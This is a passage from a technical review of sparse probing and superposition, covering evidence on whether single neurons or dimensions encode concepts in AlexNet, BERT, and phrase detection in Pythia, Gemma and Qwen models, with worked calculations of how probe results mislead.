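Fong and Vedaldi blamed unstable training, since parts are small and hard to segment, materials are unlike the objects that AlexNet learned from, and fitting more weights makes a poor solution more likely. For each concept, they also compared a probe on the whole layer with the best single filter. In conv-5, the single filter did better for about 24% of concepts in segmentation and 12% in classification. The segmentation cases were mostly concepts with 10 to 100 training examples, or objects that covered less than 1% of the image on average. Of the 133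 classification cases, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples, and all but one had fewer than 100.

With so few examples, a large probe overfits, which means that it learns accidents of the training images. The bell-curve model from the previous section gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose one filter has d′ = 2 for a concept and the other 255 carry no information about it. The probe weights each filter by the difference between its average response to positive and to negative training images. With 20 positive images and plenty of negative ones, each useless filter gets a random weight with a standard deviation of 1/√20 ≈ 0.22. The probe's weighted sum then has a gap of 2 × 2 = 4 and a variance of about 2² + 255/20 = 16.75, so

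d′ ≈ 4/√16.75 ≈ 0.98

Accuracy on new images drops from 0.84 with the one good filter to 0.69 with all 256. With 1,000 positive images, accuracy with all 256 filters would be 0.83, almost as good as with the single filter.

A flat curve can have the same cause, since real gains from extra filters may cancel out the losses from overfitting. A reader could easily conclude from such a curve that the concept has a dedicated filter, when in fact there are too few labelled images. Comparing scores on training and held-out images helps to identify the cause. An overfitted probe does much better on its training images than on held-out ones, while a probe whose training went wrong does badly on both.

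### One filter, many concepts

Even when a single filter does well on one concept, it may also be the best filter for others. For each filter, Fong and Vedaldi counted the concepts for which it was the best in its layer. Some sharing was inevitable, because the first layer has about 11 segmentation concepts and 19 classification concepts per filter. But the sharing was very uneven. About 15% of first-layer filters were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and a similar share were the best for at least 30 in classification. In most layers, a substantial share of the filters were not the best for any concept.

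Some of these shared filters respond to a single concept that isn't in the list of labels. Filter 66 in conv-5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. A 1-sparse probe for "sheep" might choose it and score fairly well, although the filter is better described as a detector for the bodies of farm animals. Other filters may respond to unrelated things, and the count of concepts per filter doesn't distinguish the two cases.

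The same applies to the overlap between classes. Agrawal and colleagues took the 50 most useful conv-5 filters for each of their 20 classes and found that most pairs of classes had few filters in common, though related classes were more likely to share them. But 20 lists of 50 make 1,000 entries for 256 filters, so the average filter was on about four lists. Filters can therefore be widely shared overall even when most pairs of classes have few in common.

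### Newer networks and other kinds of training

A network's training affects how much a probe gains from extra filters. Fong and Vedaldi also probed versions of AlexNet that had learned without human labels, for example by tracking objects in video or predicting sounds. In these networks, using all the filters instead of only the best one multiplied segmentation scores by five or six, compared with two to four in networks trained on labels. Fong and Vedaldi took this to mean that training without labels spreads concepts over more filters. That fits the fine-tuning result for fc-7. However, the ratio can also be large because the best single filter performed very poorly.

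Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, repeated the segmentation comparison on six more recent networks, including vision transformers. Probes using one filter did worst, and those using 16 did worse than those using the full set. The gap is hard to interpret, partly because they kept the 16 largest weights from the full probe and set the others to zero, apparently without retraining, which makes small probes look worse than they would if retrained. Also, the transformer "filters" were coordinates of the MLP's output, which come after the neurons, and there is much less reason to expect them to line up with features.

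Their other results suggest that extra filters help partly because a concept can combine several narrower ones. They fitted a separate set of weights for each image and looked for clusters in those weights. In networks trained to detect objects, the weights for "car" formed separate clusters for nearby, middle-distance and distant cars, so a probe for "car" may need a filter for each.

The best recent curve for actual neurons comes from *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026), which studies whether deleting most of a vision transformer's weights makes it easier to interpret. Zhang probed for 100 ImageNet classes in the MLP neurons of DeiT-III, which has 12 blocks with 3,072 of these neurons each. The score was AUROC, the probability that a random image of the class gets a higher probe output than a random image of another class, so guessing gives 0.5. With no weights deleted, the best neuron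 in an early block averaged 0.782, and the best eight together reached 0.884. In late blocks, eight neurons reached 0.963.

Under the bell-curve model, AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), so d′² rises from about 1.2 with one neuron to 2.9 with eight in the early blocks. Eight equally good, independent neurons would have raised d′² to 9.7 and AUROC to 0.986. The seven added neurons must therefore be weaker than the first or share many errors. This estimate is rough because the scores are averages over many classes and blocks. Each probe also had only about 25 positive training images, so much larger values of k would lead to overfitting on this dataset.

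Deleting 90% of the weights lowered the score for the best single neuron in the early blocks from 0.782 to 0.702, but it lowered the score for eight neurons only from 0.884 to 0.857. A researcher who tested only single neurons (k=1) would have overestimated how much class information the early blocks had lost.

Further training can also make individual neurons much less selective for a class while the network remains almost as good at recognising it. For the last block, Zhang took the 50 neurons with the most influence on each class and used AUROC to measure how well each one separated that class from the others. Two more passes through the ImageNet training data, with no weights deleted, cut the average AUROC from 0.853 to 0.773. A gentler version of this training cut it to 0.798, while the network's accuracy at naming images fell only from 83.7% to 83.0%.

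AlexNet is also tiny by current standards, and size may matter. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. The number of these shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Their vision models range from about 40,000 neurons to 600,000, a factor of 15, so the number of shared neurons should increase by a factor of four to seven. The shared neurons also became more selective as the models grew, while the rest stayed less selective. They didn't plot accuracy against k, but their results suggest that a large vision model should have more neurons that do well at k=1, and that these should make up a smaller share of all its neurons.

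## Grammar in word representations: from a handful of dimensions to thousands

Grammar is well suited to accuracy curves because linguists have already labelled the grammatical features of words in large collections of text. In the Universal Dependencies treebanks, which cover dozens of languages, a word such as "has" is labelled third person, singular and present tense. Person, number and tense are attributes, and each has a short list of possible values.

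Most studies of grammar have probed word representations, the vectors that a model assigns to words. The researchers call each element a neuron, but "dimension" is safer because many of these elements are not direct outputs of an elementwise nonlinearity.

### One fit for every subset

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, distinguished extrinsic probing, which tests whether a representation contains some information, from intrinsic probing, which aims to find the dimensions that hold it. They chose up to 50 dimensions greedily, starting with the best single one and repeatedly adding whichever helped most alongside those already chosen. Unlike ranking by mean difference, this avoids picking near-copies of the same dimension. But with an ordinary probe, it requires training a new classifier for every candidate at every step. Choosing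 50 dimensions from a 768-dimensional vector would take 768 + 767 + … + 719, or about 37,000 probes, for one attribute in one language.

They avoided this by fitting one multivariate normal distribution (a Gaussian) to the vectors of all words with a given value, such as past tense. Each value v then has a mean vector μᵥ and a covariance matrix Σᵥ. For any set C of dimensions, the probability that a word has value v is

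p(v | h_C) ∝ p(v) · N(h_C; μᵥ[C], Σᵥ[C])

where h_C is the part of the word's vector that lies in C, p(v) is how common the value is, and N is the Gaussian density. The brackets mean that only the entries for C are kept. If a whole vector follows a Gaussian, any part of it does too, with the matching entries of the same mean and covariance. So after a single fit, testing a new subset takes a lookup and a little arithmetic. The whole study ran in under three days on one GPU.

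The Gaussian probe differs slightly from the k-sparse probe defined earlier. Each value has its own covariance matrix, so the boundary between two values can curve. The probe can therefore use a dimension that has the same average for past and present tense but varies more for one of them, which a linear probe can't.

### Ten dimensions or thirty-five

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared two kinds of word vector in 36 languages. fastText gives each word one fixed vector of 300 dimensions, whatever the sentence. BERT, a language model from 2018, gives a word a different vector in each context, and they used the 768 dimensions of its final layer. Their main score was normalised mutual information:

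1 − (the probe's average log loss) / (the entropy of the values)

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct value. A score of 0 means that the probe does no better than a guess based on how common each value is, and a score of 1 means that it always gives the correct value a probability of 1.

Averaged over languages and attributes, the best two fastText dimensions scored 0.306, about twice as much as BERT's best two. At 50 dimensions, fastText's average lead was only 0.053, and BERT was ahead on animacy, gender and number. Adding dimensions helped little beyond about 10 for fastText and about 35 for BERT, so fastText packs grammatical information into fewer dimensions. A comparison at 50 dimensions alone would miss this because the scores are almost the same, and one at two dimensions alone would wrongly suggest that fastText holds twice as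 much information.

Part of fastText's lead when the probe uses few dimensions may come from its shorter vectors. Suppose, in the bell-curve model, that a two-valued attribute has a total d′ of 6 and lies in a random direction, with equal variation in every direction. In a 300-dimensional vector, a probe would reach an accuracy of about 0.77 with the best two dimensions and 0.99 with the best 50. In a 768-dimensional vector, it would reach about 0.69 and 0.96. The shorter vector's lead would therefore shrink from about 0.08 to 0.03, even though neither code tends to line up with its axes.

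In the same example, the best 35 of 768 dimensions would give 0.94. So BERT's grammar doesn't have to be aligned with individual dimensions for a few dozen of them to suffice. Some attributes do seem to be concentrated in fewer dimensions than they would be with random axes. For instance, two BERT dimensions largely separate past from present tense in English.

### Two ways to misread the score

In Latin, the probe's accuracy averaged just over 65% with either kind of vector, about the same as the 65% from always guessing the most common value. Normalised mutual information, a fairer measure of what the probe had learned, was close to zero.

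The vectors may contain Latin grammar even with a result of zero. The training set had only about 5,000 Latin words labelled for number, compared with about 640,000 for Czech, so the probe may have had too little data.

The other problem is that the estimated information sometimes fell when the probe was given more dimensions. As with the AlexNet filters, the fall must come from the probe. Where the activations aren't bell-shaped, the Gaussian model can give a wrong answer high probability, which log loss penalises heavily. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues dealt with this by reporting the best estimate that any subset of the chosen dimensions had reached. That is a valid lower bound, but a curve drawn this way can never go down, so when it levels off, either the extra dimensions add no information or the probe has begun to fail.

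### A probe trained on missing dimensions

In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) replaced the Gaussian with a linear probe trained to work when dimensions are missing. At each training step they drew random subsets of dimensions, set the others to zero, and adjusted the weights to predict well from those that remained. They also adjusted the probability of drawing each dimension so that useful ones were drawn more often. The same weights then work for every subset, and the greedy search runs as before.

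They tested the probes on 29 combinations of language and attribute in multilingual BERT. The table gives the average normalised mutual information for randomly chosen dimensions. The middle column shows results for a linear probe trained on all 768 dimensions and then tested with some of them set to zero.

| Dimensions read | Gaussian | Linear, trained on all dimensions | Linear, trained on random subsets |
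|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.04 |
| 50 | −1.20 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| 250 | −61.70 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 768 | −1,067 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

A negative score means that the probe's predictions were worse than the base rates alone. The Gaussian probe often still had the highest accuracy, so its top choice tended to be right even though its probabilities were far off. When Stańczak and colleagues chose dimensions greedily, the Gaussian and the new probe did about equally well at small k, but the new one did much better at larger k. Some of the levelling-off at around 35 BERT dimensions therefore probably came from the Gaussian probe rather than BERT.

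The new probe has its own bias, which makes information look more spread out than it is. It shares weights across subsets of dimensions, and this lowers its scores most when the subsets are small. For six of the combinations, the researchers also trained a separate probe for every subset, which takes hours instead of minutes. With 50 random dimensions, the separate probes scored 0.36 and the shared one 0.21. With 500, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77.

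Memorisation can also inflate a curve. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label and measured how much better a probe did on real grammar than on the random labels. The Gaussian probe had a smaller margin than a linear one, which suggests that some of its accuracy came from recognising particular words. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, prevented this by testing only on words whose dictionary forms were absent from the training data. They applied the subset-trained probe to 43 languages and found that two languages shared, on average, about 10 of their top 50 dimensions for the same attribute, compared with about three expected by chance in a 768-dimensional vector. The overlap suggests that languages share directions for grammar. It isn't evidence for dedicated dimensions, because shared directions would produce overlap on any set of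 axes.

Some evidence suggests that models use the dimensions that probing studies select. Antverg and Belinkov ranked BERT's final-layer dimensions by mean difference and shifted the top 30 from one English tense towards the other. In 46% of cases, BERT then predicted the same verb in a different tense. But setting 200 or more dimensions to zero usually left the prediction unchanged, evidently because the remaining dimensions still held the information. The ranking method made little difference to this result.

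### Minimal sets of neurons

Other researchers gave the probe many labels to choose from at once and found that it needed many more dimensions. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) studied translation and language models built from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. They trained a linear probe with both L1 and L2 penalties and ranked dimensions by the size of their weights, taking the top ones for each label in turn.

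They retrained the probe on the top or bottom 10%, 15% and 20% of dimensions, without setting a target accuracy. For English parts of speech in a translation model, accuracy was 93.5% with all dimensions, 89.1% with the top 10% and 80.6% with the bottom 10%. The high score for the bottom 10% suggests that the information is widespread. However, accuracy with the top 20% was still only 91.2%, slightly below the 91.6% from a lookup table that ignores context and gives each word its most common tag.

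The number of important dimensions varied greatly between labels. Names of months had just a couple, while nouns, verbs and adjectives had several dozen each. Dalvi and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that open-ended categories are more distributed. The difference could equally come from what the categories contain, since there are only twelve months but many thousands of nouns, which may fall into many narrower groups.

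Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, added a tolerance for lost accuracy. They joined the outputs of all of a model's layers into one vector and ranked its dimensions in the same way. They then enlarged the set of top-ranked dimensions in steps of 1% until a retrained probe came within 0.5 percentage points of the full probe's accuracy, and repeated this with a tolerance of 2 points. They used four models from 2018 and 2019: BERT, XLNet, ELMo and T-ELMo (a transformer version of ELMo).

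Two of the four tasks, part-of-speech tagging and semantic tagging (which uses labels such as "location"), are mainly about individual words. The other two are about syntax. Chunking marks where phrases begin and continue, and CCG supertagging labels each word with a detailed description of how it combines with its neighbours. Each cell gives the set size at the 0.5-point tolerance, then at the 2-point tolerance.

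| Task | Labels | BERT (9,984 dimensions) | XLNet (9,984) | T-ELMo (7,168) | ELMo (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 400 / 250 | 400 / 250 | 430 / 215 | 368 / 153 |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 400 / 250 | 400 / 400 | 716 / 286 | 307 / 307 |
| Chunking | 22 | 1,000 / 600 | 1,000 / 600 | 860 / 430 | 983 / 614 |
| CCG supertags | 1,272 | 1,500 / 698 | 1,500 / 734 | 2,365 / 716 | 1,014 / 675 |

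Durrani and colleagues concluded that a few neurons are enough to encode word-level properties, while syntax is spread over many. The largest set, 2,365 dimensions for CCG in T-ELMo, is a third of that model's total, though it shrinks to a tenth at the looser tolerance.

### More labels need more neurons

A task with many labels can require many neurons even when each label has its own. With T labels, a perfect probe would then need T − 1 neurons, because it can assign the last label when none of those neurons fires. For CCG that would be 1,271, which is within the range that Durrani and colleagues measured. Many CCG labels are rare, so a probe could probably skip some and stay within the tolerance, but it would still need many neurons.

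A distributed code could in principle need far fewer dimensions. If the labels were arranged around a circle in two dimensions, like the corners of the pentagon in the toy networks described earlier, a linear probe could use those two coordinates to distinguish any number of labels, as long as there was little noise. So the number of dimensions a probe needs for a whole task is very weak evidence of how the network represents each label.

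Per label, however, CCG needs only 0.8 to 1.9 dimensions, compared with 4 to 10 for semantic tags, 8 to 10 for parts of speech and 39 to 45 for chunking. Chunking has the fewest labels but needs about twice as many dimensions in total as part-of-speech tagging, or more, so the number of labels can't fully explain how many dimensions a task needs.

Chunking may be more distributed, but there are other possible explanations. A label such as "continues a noun phrase" covers many different situations, so it may be a union of simpler features. The training set for chunking was also about a quarter the size of the others. For BERT and XLNet, the L1 penalty selected in tuning was at least ten times weaker for the syntactic tasks than for the word-level ones. A weaker L1 penalty lets the probe spread its weight over more dimensions, which makes them harder to rank.

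That last point also applies to some seemingly strong evidence for distributed syntax. Durrani and colleagues kept a fifth of BERT's dimensions and set the rest to zero without retraining the probe. For parts of speech, accuracy was 90% with the top fifth and 28% with a random fifth. For CCG, the figures were 75% and 71%, so the ranking hardly mattered. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) reports similarly small differences between top, bottom and random sets for phrase structure. Either the information is spread throughout the dimensions or the ranking method failed to find the best ones.

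The same confound can appear with only two or three labels. Stańczak and colleagues found that information about gender rose more slowly with k in Russian and Polish, which have three genders, than in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two. They inferred that gender information is more dispersed in Russian and Polish, but a third gender would require a second neuron even in a fully dedicated code.

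A two-way label removes this problem. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes on Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to tell ordinary sentences from ones with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They used an L1 penalty to select dimensions from all layers together, then retrained on the selected ones. Probes that used only 0.01% of the dimensions, or about ten, still worked well on a separate set of carefully constructed grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Grammaticality is as syntactic as CCG tags are, so syntax doesn't always take thousands of dimensions. Probes using random sets of the same size also did fairly well, but they fell further behind as the sets got smaller. This suggests that many dimensions carry a little of the information and a few carry much more.

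### Dimensions that aren't neurons

BERT's output dimensions are coordinates of its residual stream, which in principle has no privileged basis. Counts such as 35 or 1,500 dimensions therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. This objection applies less to the LSTM states that Dalvi and colleagues probed, because an LSTM applies elementwise nonlinearities to them.

Some neurons do seem to track grammatical number. Arora and colleagues looked at the MLP neurons that matter most when a model completes phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" or "has". In the middle layers, they found neurons that respond to whether the subject is singular or plural, active on the noun and on the preposition after it. In very late layers, they found neurons for the number of the upcoming verb, including one that fires before forms of "to be" in several languages. The researchers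 described these neurons from the text that activates them most, which doesn't show how they respond to other text. The neurons are therefore good candidates for a high score at k=1, but they haven't been shown to be dedicated to number.

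## Two-word phrases in early layers: near-perfect single neurons that are not dedicated

Language models have to recognise many words and phrases that span several tokens. "Social security" is two tokens, and it means more than "social" plus "security". Single words can also be split. Pythia has one token for "Harvard" after a space, but otherwise uses two, "Har" and "vard". A common hypothesis, called detokenization, is that early layers join such pieces into more useful units.

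Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested this by intervening on the model in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They split words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token into two pieces. The model reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". For many such pairs, which share their second piece, they copied the output of the second layer's attention (the component that moves information between tokens) from the successful run into the failed one. On average this closed 53% of the gap to the successful word's normal representation. When the two words shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output had almost no effect, while copying the MLP's output closed 53% of the gap. So attention brings in the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the current one. Attention and the MLP played these same roles in twelve models, within roughly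 the first third of their layers.

If early MLPs do the same for phrases, they can't give each phrase its own neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, counted 30.9 million different two-word phrases in a billion tokens of web text. A model can ignore most of these, but a layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model has only 16,384 neurons.

### Testing neurons against near misses

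Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "living room". They left out pairs in which one word makes the other easy to guess. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short passages that end with it and 8,000 that end with a word pair sharing only one of its words. Half of those pairs keep the first word, such as "social media" for "social security", and half keep the second, such as "national security". The probe uses neuron activations at the last token.

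These negatives are hard in one respect. A neuron that responds to the word "security" alone fires on all 2,000 positives and on 4,000 negatives, so its precision is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.5. To do better, a neuron has to combine the two words. Suppose attention supplies x = 1 when the previous word is "social", and the current token supplies y = 1 when it is "security". A neuron that computes

ReLU(x + y − 1)

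then outputs 1 for the phrase and 0 for either word without the other. Pythia's first layer can't do this, because its MLP runs in parallel with attention and depends only on the current token.

For each phrase, Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons in later layers that separated positives from near misses almost perfectly. This is more informative than a high score at k=2 would be, because a single neuron that passes the near-miss test must have combined the words itself. With two neurons, a linear probe could add one that detects "social" as the previous word to one that detects "security" as the current word. The total would be 2 for the phrase and at most 1 for a near miss, even if nothing in the layer represented the phrase. Neurons that detect the previous word are quite plausible, since *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes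 one that fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma.

But these neurons aren't dedicated to single phrases. In 300 million tokens of varied text, they fired for a huge variety of unrelated ones. One neuron in the second layer of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model responds to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". Looking only at this neuron's strongest responses would be misleading, because 16 of the top 20 in a sample of ten billion tokens were to the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

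The near-miss test can't detect this because every negative shares a word with the target, so "International Coven" never appears among the negatives for "prime factors". One hint of it in the scores was that all the phrase neurons had higher recall than precision.

### How three shared neurons can isolate one phrase

Gurnee and colleagues give an example of three neurons in one layer that all fire for "social security" and mostly stay quiet for its near misses. Each also fires for other phrases, sometimes more strongly. Yet the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word pair they observed. Some invented numbers show how this works:

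| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| prime factors | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| living room | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| side effects | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

No threshold on neuron A alone isolates "social security", because "prime factors" activates it more strongly. Neurons B and C have the same problem with other phrases. But a threshold of 5 on the sum of the three activations isolates "social security", since only that phrase activates all three neurons.

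This works only if no other phrase strongly activates two of the three neurons. If "prime factors" also scored 4 on neuron B, its sum would be 8. Even with this restriction, a layer can fit many phrases. Suppose each phrase uses three neurons and no two phrases share more than one. Each phrase then uses up three pairs of neurons, so a layer of n neurons has room for at most n(n−1)/6 phrases. For the 8,192 neurons in a layer of Pythia 1B, that is about 11 million phrases, with each neuron used by about 4,000 of them.

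A real layer surely falls far short of this limit, because it has to detect the phrases as well as store them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes families of simple logical tasks for which computing the answers provably takes a wider network than storing them.

The scheme also depends on phrases being mutually exclusive. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so the sum never mixes two of them. If "prime factors" and "living room" could end at the same token, they would add up to 7 and cause a false alarm.

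Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. When only one of two features is present at a time, the network has to separate strong activations from weak ones, which a thresholding nonlinearity does easily. When both can be present together, the network also has to treat a medium activation (one feature) and a high one (both features) as equivalent, which is much harder. Phrases are also easier to detect because they are either present or absent. Whether a text is French may depend on many small pieces of evidence, so a weak but genuine signal for French could look like interference from something else.

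Mutual exclusivity between features helps superposition but isn't strictly necessary. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes small networks that store which words occur in passages of internet text. Words that often appear together can have overlapping directions that reinforce each other, so some interference is useful.

### Why the data decide whether one neuron is enough

Suppose each of several neurons always fires on the target phrase and also fires on 5% of other inputs, independently of the others. A probe that reads k of them answers "yes" only if all k fire. Its recall is 1 and its false-alarm rate is 0.05ᵏ. If the phrase makes up a share π of the inputs,

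precision = π / (π + (1 − π) × 0.05ᵏ)

The table compares a probing dataset in which a fifth of the examples are positive with text in which the phrase occurs once in 10,000 tokens.

| Neurons (k) | Precision at 20% | F1 at 20% | Precision at 1 in 10,000 | F1 at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
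| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The neurons are the same in both cases. On the probing dataset, F1 starts at 0.91 and is flat from k=2, which many researchers would take as a sign of a dedicated neuron. In the rarer setting, F1 starts near zero and climbs over the first four neurons, which they would take as a sign of superposition.

Most phrases are rarer than one in 10,000. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted phrases as common if they occurred at least three times per million tokens. At that rate, four neurons give a precision of only 0.32, and five give 0.91. In general, each additional neuron offsets a twentyfold drop in frequency.

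Real neurons won't be this independent, and shared false alarms limit precision. If one input in 1,000 sets off every neuron, precision for a phrase that occurs once in 10,000 tokens can't exceed about 0.09, however many neurons the probe reads.

### A larger test in newer models

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar experiment with 1,500 common phrases whose two words appear together far more often than chance would predict. They used 1,600 positive examples and 1,600 near misses for each phrase, and probed the first six layers of three recent models.

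For two of the models, they compared neurons with the units of transcoders, called latents. A transcoder is a large dictionary of latents that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input with only a few active at a time. The third model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, is a mixture of experts.

For each phrase, they also took the unit that gave the best 1-sparse probe and found the passage in a web corpus that activated it most. The last column of the table shows how often that passage contained the phrase. The other columns give the range of averages over the six layers for AUC, which Zhang called AUROC.

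| Units | AUC at k=1 | AUC at k=8 | Top example contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder latents | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder latents | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, routed experts' neurons | 0.873–0.957 | 0.957–0.997 | 20.1% |

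Shabalin and Piotrowski report a mean AUC of 0.988 for the neurons. That is well above the averages for single neurons in any one layer, so it probably reflects choosing the best layer for each phrase, using several neurons, or both. The neurons scored well on the probing data, but none of the 1,500 top examples for Gemma 3 4B contained the right phrase.

A neuron can have an AUC this high and still have tiny precision in real text, because AUC doesn't depend on how rare the phrase is. An AUC of 0.988 means that, on average, 1.2% of negatives outrank a positive. When a phrase occurs three times per million tokens, there are about 333,000 other tokens for each occurrence. If these are as hard to distinguish from the phrase as the near misses are, about 4,000 of them will outrank each occurrence.

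AUC is a poor measure of this. For example, a second transcoder for Qwen 3 4B had an AUC similar to that of the transcoder in the table, but its top examples contained the phrase only 2.6% of the time.

The gain from k=1 to k=8 is also hard to interpret. A neuron that responds only to the second word of a phrase has an AUC of 0.75 on these data, because its activation is higher on the phrase than on the half of the near misses that lack that word, and equal on the rest. Adding a neuron for the first word would raise the AUC to 1. Some of the improvement in Gemma 3 4B may therefore come from the probe combining the two words.

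Looking only at the top example is a strict test, since a neuron could respond strongly to the right phrase and slightly more strongly to something else. But if each neuron responded equally to 100 phrases, about 15 of the 1,500 top examples should have matched by chance. Finding none suggests that each neuron responds to at least several hundred things, or that the target is rarely among those it responds to most. This fits Elhage and colleagues' observation that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic.

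The mixture of experts may do better because it has more neurons. Each layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 routed experts with 704 neurons each, or about 90,000 neurons, compared with 10,240 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. An expert also processes only the tokens that the router sends to it, which prevents many false alarms. The top example came from general web text, so this result avoids the problem of testing an expert's neurons only on the text it receives. A match still doesn't show that a neuron is dedicated, because other phrases may activate it a little less strongly.

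### Is this superposition or a rotation?

Neurons can also be polysemantic without any superposition if the feature directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes. Gurnee and colleagues argue for superposition by claiming that the layer represents more features than it has neurons and that the neuron axes are meaningful.

They support the first claim by arguing that models respond appropriately to more phrases, names and facts than they have neurons. This is persuasive, but 21 phrases in a layer of thousands of neurons don't establish the claim directly. Counting more phrases than neurons in one layer may be possible. Shabalin and Piotrowski had 11,614 phrases that were common enough and had enough near misses, more than the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. Finding all of them in one layer would be strong evidence, provided that the probes detected the phrases themselves and not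 just their separate words.

To test the second claim, Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons with random directions in four early layers of Pythia 1B. They multiplied the activations by a random matrix, trained 1-sparse probes on the 100 most promising coordinates, and kept the 50 best F1 scores. They averaged these scores over five random matrices, then repeated the procedure on the original neurons. Individual neurons predicted the phrases better than random directions did. One to five neurons usually stood out, but the rest of the top 50 still scored well.

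This makes an arbitrary rotation unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a structured code with fewer features than neurons, in which small groups of neurons represent small groups of features along directions at right angles to each other. The comparison may also understate how well phrases align with neurons because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the near-miss task is easy, and a random direction can score well by detecting the surrounding topic.

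### Large weights and negative biases

Their other evidence comes from the weights. Consider n mutually exclusive features stored at equal angles around a circle of radius α. The network reads them back by taking the dot product with each feature's direction, adding a bias b and applying a ReLU. The correct feature gives α² + b, and its nearest neighbour gives α² cos(2π/n) + b. For these to be exactly 1 and 0,

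α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

With 5 features, α is 1.2 and b is −0.45. With 100 features, α is 22.5 and b is about −506. Features lie closer together when more of them share the two dimensions, so the network needs larger weights to separate them and a more negative bias to keep neighbouring features from activating.

Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias in all seven Pythia models. The results for the early layers clearly differed from those for later layers in the direction expected from superposition. The researchers inferred that roughly the first quarter of the layers use much more superposition than the rest.

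The calculation is about storage, though. It uses one output unit per feature, whereas the MLP supposedly has fewer neurons than features. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that something else could explain the weights.

Large weights and large negative biases are weak evidence for superposition. A large negative bias keeps a neuron silent on most inputs, which is useful whether the neuron responds to one rare thing or to hundreds. In later work, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in separately trained GPT-2 models. These neurons usually had clear interpretations and activation patterns typical of monosemantic neurons, but they also had large weights and large negative biases. In the small networks studied in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022), monosemantic neurons had negative biases,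 while polysemantic ones had positive biases.

### The kink in the log loss

F1 is nearly at its maximum once a few neurons separate the examples, so it can't show whether more neurons help. Log loss can show this because it keeps falling as the probe assigns higher probability to correct answers. This matters because a model may use more neurons for a phrase than are needed to classify it, since later layers need a wide gap between the phrase and everything else.

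In Pythia 1B, the log loss on held-out examples fell as a power law in k, so each doubling of k cut it by about the same proportion. After a kink in the curve, extra neurons brought no improvement. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the kink indicates the true number of neurons the model uses for a phrase.

The power law suggests that the neurons are unequal or that their errors overlap. For the independent neurons in the earlier calculation, with 20% positives, the lowest possible log loss would be 0.108 at k=1, 0.011 at k=2 and 0.0009 at k=3. Each added neuron would cut the loss about tenfold, which is much faster than a power law.

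The kink is harder to interpret, because Gurnee and colleagues found one for random directions too. A random direction mixes all the neurons in the layer, so the number of directions at the kink can't be a count of neurons. Both kinks may well come from something the two cases share, such as the limited number of training examples. With 2,000 positives, a probe that already separates the classes gains little from more inputs and can lose accuracy by overfitting.

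The kink probably also depends on the negatives. In the false-alarm table, a third neuron adds almost nothing when a fifth of the inputs are positive, but a fourth is still very useful when the phrase is rare. The kink would be much better evidence of how many neurons the model uses if it stayed at the same k with many more examples and with negatives drawn from all kinds of text, and if it disappeared for random directions.

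## Text language, code and document type: the strongest cases for dedicated neurons

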